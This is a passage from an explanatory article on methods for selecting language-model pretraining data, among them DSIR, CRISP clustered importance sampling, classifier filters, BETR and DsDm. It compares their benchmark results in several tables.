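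The features also determine which texts count as similar. Word pairs preserve very little of a text's order or meaning, so DSIR cannot distinguish a sound argument from a muddled one in the same words. But richer features are not always better. A preliminary version of DSIR that used features from a neural network scored 81.40 on GLUE, lower than the version that used hashed words.

A small target sample makes the shares t_j unreliable, and the product in step 3 compounds the errors. One version of DSIR used a vocabulary of about 50,000 single tokens, some of which never occurred in the target. Any document containing one of those tokens would have had a weight of zero, so Xie and colleagues mixed a tiny uniform share into the frequencies. Even so, one token that is absent from the target but makes up 0.01% of the pool divides a document's weight by about 500,000.

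### Clustered importance sampling

*Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered Importance Sampling* (Grangier, Fan and colleagues, 2024) replaces word counts with clusters of similar text. Its method, CRISP, scales up a simpler version from *Need a Small Specialized Language Model?* (2024).

1. Cut the pool into windows of 1,024 tokens and use a neural network to turn each into a vector that reflects its meaning.
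2. Group the vectors into clusters.
3. Assign the target examples to the same clusters and count the share in each.
4. For each training example, draw a cluster according to the target shares, then draw a random window of the pool from that cluster.

A window from cluster c thus appears in proportion to w(c) = p_T(c)/p_S(c), much as in the example with young and old people. The method assumes that text within a cluster has the same distribution in the pool and the target. Smaller clusters make this more plausible, but their target shares are harder to estimate. Among settings from 64 clusters to 16.7 million, about 260,000 usually worked best. With 16.7 million, the model began to overfit, with lower perplexity on the target sample than on new questions of the same kind.

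The targets in the table below are training questions from three benchmarks, each with between 200,000 and two million tokens. The figures are accuracies in percent for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens.

| Target | ARC-Easy (science) | MMLU (many subjects) | RewardBench (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4 | 30.1 | 62.2 |
| ARC | 71.3 | 28.9 | 60.9 |
| MMLU | 63.4 | 33.4 | 65.2 |
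| RewardBench | 42.4 | 26.4 | 70.1 |
| All three | 68.6 | 31.1 | 70.9 |

Selecting training data for each target benchmark improved the score on that benchmark, but selecting for RewardBench lowered the ARC-Easy score by 16 points. CRISP also did better than a classifier filter and than DoGE, which learns how much to draw from each cluster during training. Grangier and colleagues ran DoGE with only 64 clusters because it takes a lot of compute with many, so the comparison does not isolate the value of importance weights.

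Drawing from clusters can select the same window repeatedly. When Grangier and colleagues cut the pool from over 30 trillion tokens to 120 billion, the model trained on each selected window 22.5 times on average, and the benefit disappeared late in training.

### Resemblance and usefulness

All these methods assume that text resembling the target makes good training data. Many developers use quality filters based on the same assumption. They train a classifier to separate a trusted reference set from the pool and keep the highest-scoring documents. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) warns that no reference set is likely to contain every kind of good text.

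Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) point out in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that an ideal classifier ranks documents by the density ratio, but keeping the top-ranked documents does not reproduce the reference distribution. Suppose three kinds of text make up 80%, 15% and 5% of the pool and 20%, 30% and 50% of the reference set. Their density ratios are 0.25, 2 and 10. Importance resampling gives the reference mix of 20%, 30% and 50%. Keeping the top fifth of the pool gives 0%, 75% and 25%, and keeping the top twentieth gives only the third kind.

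In Nait Saada and colleagues' experiments with models of 350 million parameters, stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, but beyond some point it made the models worse at predicting the reference text. Models trained on data selected by CRISP predicted the reference text better. They were also more accurate than models trained on filtered data when the reference set was ARC-Easy, but less accurate when it was OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The researchers conclude that filters help mainly by removing bad text, including the parts of the reference set that resemble it.

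They also used the top 20% of the pool, ranked by similarity to OpenOrca, as a new and very large reference set. Training directly on this set gave 50.1% accuracy, while training on the 1% of the pool that a second filter selected gave 53.8%. Data that matches the target exactly can therefore produce a worse model than data that differs from it in a helpful way, although this reference set was filtered web text and not a curated collection.

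*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tests the choice of target more directly. Its method, BETR, ranks documents by their similarity to individual benchmark questions. Average accuracy on ten benchmarks was 56.0% without filtering and 60.9% with 39 other benchmarks as the target. Using Wikipedia, a common stand-in for quality, as the target did not help (55.9%).

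### Selecting by effect on the model

A developer can select documents by their estimated effect on the trained model rather than by resemblance. *DsDm* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) approximates the loss on target tasks as a sum of fixed contributions, one from each training example. It estimates these contributions from the gradients of small models and keeps the examples that lower the loss most.

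They compared the methods on 15 benchmarks with models of 1.3 billion parameters. DSIR and the classifier targeted a mix of Wikipedia, books and other web pages, while DsDm targeted three question-answering and text-completion tasks.

| Selection | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 36.3% |
| Classifier | 35.6% |
| DSIR | 35.2% |
| DsDm | 38.3% |
| Random, with twice the computation | 38.3% |

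DSIR and the classifier still failed to beat random selection when Engstrom and colleagues gave them DsDm's three tasks as targets, so the different targets do not explain the gap. For a reading-comprehension task based on Wikipedia, DSIR selected encyclopedic prose, while DsDm's selections included an advertisement that contained a question. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that selecting for similarity to a fixed source reduces diversity too much.

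*Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (2024) selects data using existing models instead of training small ones. The method favours text on which models with lower loss tend to have better benchmark scores. It beat uniform sampling on seven of eight tasks in the paper's larger experiment.

Learned data mixtures set the share of training data that comes from each group of documents, such as a website, topic or cluster. Developers tune these shares through separate small training runs or adjust them while the model trains. This takes far less compute than estimating an effect for every document, but it treats all documents in a group as equally useful.

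### DSIR in recent comparisons

Kim and colleagues ran one of the most careful comparisons that include DSIR. They trained models on 70 billion tokens from the same pool, with three training seeds per method, and gave DSIR and a simpler filter the same target of seven benchmarks. The filter removes a document if doing so brings the pool's word frequencies closer to the target's, which is essentially Klakow's rule. The accuracies below are percentages for FineWeb-Edu, a pool of web pages already filtered for educational value.

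| Model size and benchmarks | Random | DSIR | Word-frequency filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 billion parameters, seven targeted | 59.1 | 60.2 | 61.9 |
| 1.34 billion parameters, four others | 42.6 | 41.1 | 43.4 |
| 3.33 billion parameters, seven targeted | 62.8 | 62.8 | 64.6 |
| 3.33 billion parameters, four others | 44.9 | 43.4 | 45.6 |

On a second pool, DSIR also fell below random selection on the benchmarks outside the target. Kim and colleagues attribute much of its shortfall on the targeted benchmarks to a length bias in its scores, which Moore and Lewis had avoided by dividing by length. Xie and colleagues could not have seen this bias in their experiments because their chunks all had the same number of words. They also fine-tuned their models before testing them, while Kim and colleagues and Engstrom and colleagues did not. The later results therefore limit where DSIR helps more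 than they contradict the original results.

DSIR now serves mainly as a low-compute baseline. *Aligning the Query Space* (2026) uses it this way for models of up to about one billion parameters. *DAiSy* (2026), which repeatedly re-estimates documents' usefulness during training, outperformed DSIR at 124 million parameters. To reach the same loss on the target tasks as uniform sampling, DAiSy needed 7.6 times fewer tokens at that size and 4.7 times fewer at 720 million parameters.

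Developers of larger models more often use classifier filters. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a technical report on models for phones and other small devices, describes choosing a simple word-based classifier because having a language model score every document would take far more computation. How much data to discard depends on the size of the training run. In the BETR experiments, the best share of the pool to keep grew from 3% at 10^20 training operations to a projected 30% at 10^23, so a filter tuned on a small model may be too strict for a large one.
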